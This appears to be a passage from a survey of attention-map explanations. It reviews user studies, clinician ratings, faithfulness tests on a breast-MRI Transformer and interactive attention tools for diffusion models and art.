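If a map explains how a model works, people who have studied some maps should be better at guessing the model's output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a test of this with crowdworkers. Each worker saw 60 film reviews, 40 of them with an explanation of the model's prediction, and guessed the model's output for the other 20. The researchers picked the reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them, because otherwise workers could have succeeded just by judging the reviews.

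Workers who had seen attention highlights guessed correctly 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME, another method of scoring words, and 75% for words highlighted at random. None of the differences was statistically significant, but individual workers varied so much that the test could have missed a modest benefit. *ALMANACS* (2023) ran a version with a language model in place of the workers, and attention explanations did not improve the model's predictions on average either.

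In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people edit a map instead of just looking at it. Their bird classifier compares patches of a photograph with patches of training photographs, so its map shows the patches it matched, not attention weights. Eighteen machine learning experts made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's answer, which was wrong about half the time. They were right in 72.7% of cases with a fixed explanation and 73.6% when they could choose the patches themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant.

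The experts had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers. With the editable map, they accepted 87% of the classifier's correct answers but rejected only 59% of its wrong ones. When the classifier repeated a wrong answer after they had changed the patches, they rejected it only 53% of the time, close to chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people took the repeated answer as confirmation.

*PromptCharm* (2024) had a better result with image generation. This interface for Stable Diffusion shows DAAM heat maps and has a slider that can halve or double the attention to a word. When a prompt for a wolf beside a child produced extra wolves and no child, reducing the attention to "wolf" fixed the picture. In one study, 12 people tried to reproduce target images, and a similarity score (1 for identical images) averaged 0.65 with PromptCharm, 0.57 with automatic prompt rewriting and 0.48 with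 a plain text box. However, PromptCharm also included style suggestions and a tool for repainting parts of an image. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the attention features, or whether people needed the maps once they had the slider.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered on their own, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. After seeing the explanation, they were more confident but no more accurate. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting all its answers. The study was about explanations in general, not attention maps.

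### What doctors think of the maps

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A Transformer suggested a label and highlighted words in the abstract according to the attention they received in the model's last layer, averaged over heads.

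The experts found the highlights unhelpful. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings for different displays and types of article were mostly around 2, while the model's predicted probability for its label scored above 4. The experts preferred shaded backgrounds to bars under the words, even though a bar shows the weight more exactly. They also rated their own performance highest without highlights, but with five people that could easily be chance. Carvallo and colleagues measured opinions and did not report whether the highlights changed anyone's accuracy.

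Radiologists were somewhat more positive in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), a study of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They considered attention-based maps useful in 47% of cases, compared with 39% for Grad-CAM. These too are ratings of usefulness, and they don't show that anyone made a better diagnosis.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists were 99.9% accurate with heat maps, up from 96.7% without them, and read the scans about 25% faster. The paper calls these heat maps "attention maps", but they come from Grad-CAM. The radiologists always read each scan without the map first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same scan twice. In a fairer test, they would have reread half of the scans without a map.

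### Testing heat maps on breast scans

A doctor looking at a heat map usually can't tell whether it is faithful, and the tests meant to measure faithfulness have problems too. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied these problems in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a Transformer that classifies MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared seven kinds of heat map on 116 test scans.

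Like Chefer and colleagues, they erased the most highlighted parts of each image first and measured the area under a curve, in this case of the model's confidence. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a uniform shade, and the fourth, attention masking, stopped the Transformer from attending to the patch at all. The table shows some of the areas, where lower is better:

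| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest shade in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method looked about as bad as a random order. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, so a few such patches probably confused the model wherever they were placed. Attention masking separated the methods much better, and Poolpol and colleagues recommend it. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that buys a closed system couldn't run this test without the maker's help.

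Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test is done. Their patch-removal figures support a narrower claim, that the way the test is done changes how much better than random the top two methods appear. The same two methods came first in all four columns, and the gap between them was always within the margin of error.

The researchers also warn that last-layer attention and plain rollout, unlike the gradient methods, can't explain one diagnosis in particular. With attention masking, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and plain rollout 0.413, well behind the leaders. But when they averaged the gradient-based maps over all three diagnoses, gradient-weighted rollout worsened to 0.409 and Grad-CAM to 0.475, not far from random. Much of the leaders' advantage therefore came from computing their maps for one diagnosis.

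A reader could not have learned any of this by looking at the maps. On malignant scans, most methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed a good deal. On scans without a lesion, the two best methods had similar scores but visibly different maps.

The study used one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that the low accuracy doesn't matter much, because a faithful map should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one. No clinicians took part, so we still don't know whether a more faithful map would help them.

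### Following attention through the denoising steps

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, from July 2026, describes a display for people who want to see when a word's attention settles. The display covers 60 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, each run for 30 denoising steps from 16 starting noises. The prompts range from single objects to objects with a colour, a background or a second object.

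For each word and step, the system calculates the entropy of the map,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the word's attention at each image position. Attention spread evenly over 4,096 positions has an entropy of 8.3, and attention spread evenly over 64 positions has an entropy of 4.2. A second curve shows how much the maps change from one step to the next. The user moves a slider to a step and sees the maps for two words, with the area they share and the difference between them.

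Eight people with backgrounds in machine learning, visualisation or image generation tried the interface. Their median ratings for the main views were 4 or higher out of 5, and most of them correctly reported that generation of one picture had four phases. But the interface draws those phases itself, and its designers fixed the number at four for consistency, so the answers show that people could read the display but not whether they understood the model. Nobody used a simpler display for comparison, and the paper describes the results as formative.

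### Attention as artistic material

Cole and Grierson's first tool only displayed attention, and they made a video artwork from the maps for the word "kiss". *AttentionBender* lets the user change the maps while the model is running. It can shift, rotate, flip, enlarge or blur a cross-attention map before the model multiplies the weights by the value vectors. Cole and Grierson generated 4,560 videos from five prompts to learn what these changes do.

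Shifting the maps to the right moved the scene to the right, though the subject often smeared or fell apart. Flipping them vertically distorted the picture but left the horse's head above its feet. Cole and Grierson infer that cross-attention influences where things appear, while other parts of the model determine what a horse looks like.

Even drastic changes to the map for a single noun often made hardly any difference to the video. This gives reason to doubt that the noun's heat map shows how the object got there. It also agrees with the evidence from image generators that a word's meaning can reach the picture through other tokens.

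Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson (2026) presented the newer version in June in *Real-Time AttentionBender*. It works live at about 15 frames per second and adds controls for self-attention and the feed-forward layers. Turning down the attention to "purple tulip", for instance, changes the flower's colour but not the rest of the scene. No outside users have tested either version. Cole and Grierson judged the first one through their own artistic practice, and Cole and colleagues plan studies with working artists for the second.

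An artist needs a map that responds quickly, can be altered, and has effects regular enough to learn, but it doesn't have to be a faithful explanation. Cole and Grierson progressively blurred the maps for a kissing couple, which dissolved the faces but kept the pose, and treated the sequence as a finished piece.

An auditor needs to know how often an attention map is wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the sharpness of a model's attention maps did not predict whether its answers were correct, and advises against showing sharpness to users as a sign of trustworthiness. The clinical tool in *From Attribution to Abstention* uses attention to flag statements that a model may have made up. The finding about sharpness doesn't refute this approach, because the tool measures how strongly each sentence traces back to the source. A hospital would still need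 to know how many false statements the tool misses.
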